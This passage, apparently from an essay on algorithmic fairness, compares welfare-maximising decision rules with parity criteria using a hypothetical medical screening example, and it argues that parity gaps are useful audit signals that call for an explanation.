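The argument that constraints only remove options assumes that the decision maker is trying to maximise welfare, which banks usually aren't. Ben-Porat and colleagues analyse fairness as a rule that a regulator imposes on a bank whose only aim is profit. Such a rule cannot raise the bank's profit, but it can raise borrowers' welfare. In their model, it never hurts the disadvantaged group if the regulator correctly identifies that group. Replacing the bank's objective with a welfare function might be better still, but a regulator may not have the power to do that.

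Optimising welfare also conflicts with parity less often than the argument suggests. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose building welfare functions into AI systems during or after training, and observe in a mortgage example that this can improve parity between groups. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) uses welfare to assess the parity criteria themselves.

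In the screening programme, the levelled-up screener scores highest on all three welfare functions and satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It fails predictive equality and equalised odds because of the extra false alarms in B, and predictive parity because a flag is right half the time in A and a third of the time in B. The screener that maximises the sum satisfies equal opportunity only by coincidence, because with slightly different data the threshold that did the most good in B might find 85 ill people, or 95.

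Parity is most useful as a check for discrimination that a welfare score can hide. For example, a high total of 2,850 points can include −50 for B. An auditor can often count approvals and missed cases from records, whereas benefit points depend on estimates that the organisation under investigation may have supplied. The records can also be biased, as when doctors underdiagnose an illness in B, but an outsider can at least compare them with other evidence.

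A welfare function also ranks only the options people have thought of. If nobody had proposed the levelled-up screener, the original would have come first on the sum, priority and leximin, and the authority might have stopped there. But the 20-point gap in recall would prompt it to ask whether a lower threshold or better data would find more of the ill people in B.

For that purpose, a gap should lead to an explanation, not an automatic penalty. The levelled-up screener would show a gap, since healthy people in B are twice as likely as those in A to get a needless follow-up. The authority could answer that B still gains overall according to the authority's published values, though B's members might reject those values. The levelled-down screener would show no gap, so an auditor should also ask the authority why the programme finds 20 fewer ill people in A than before.
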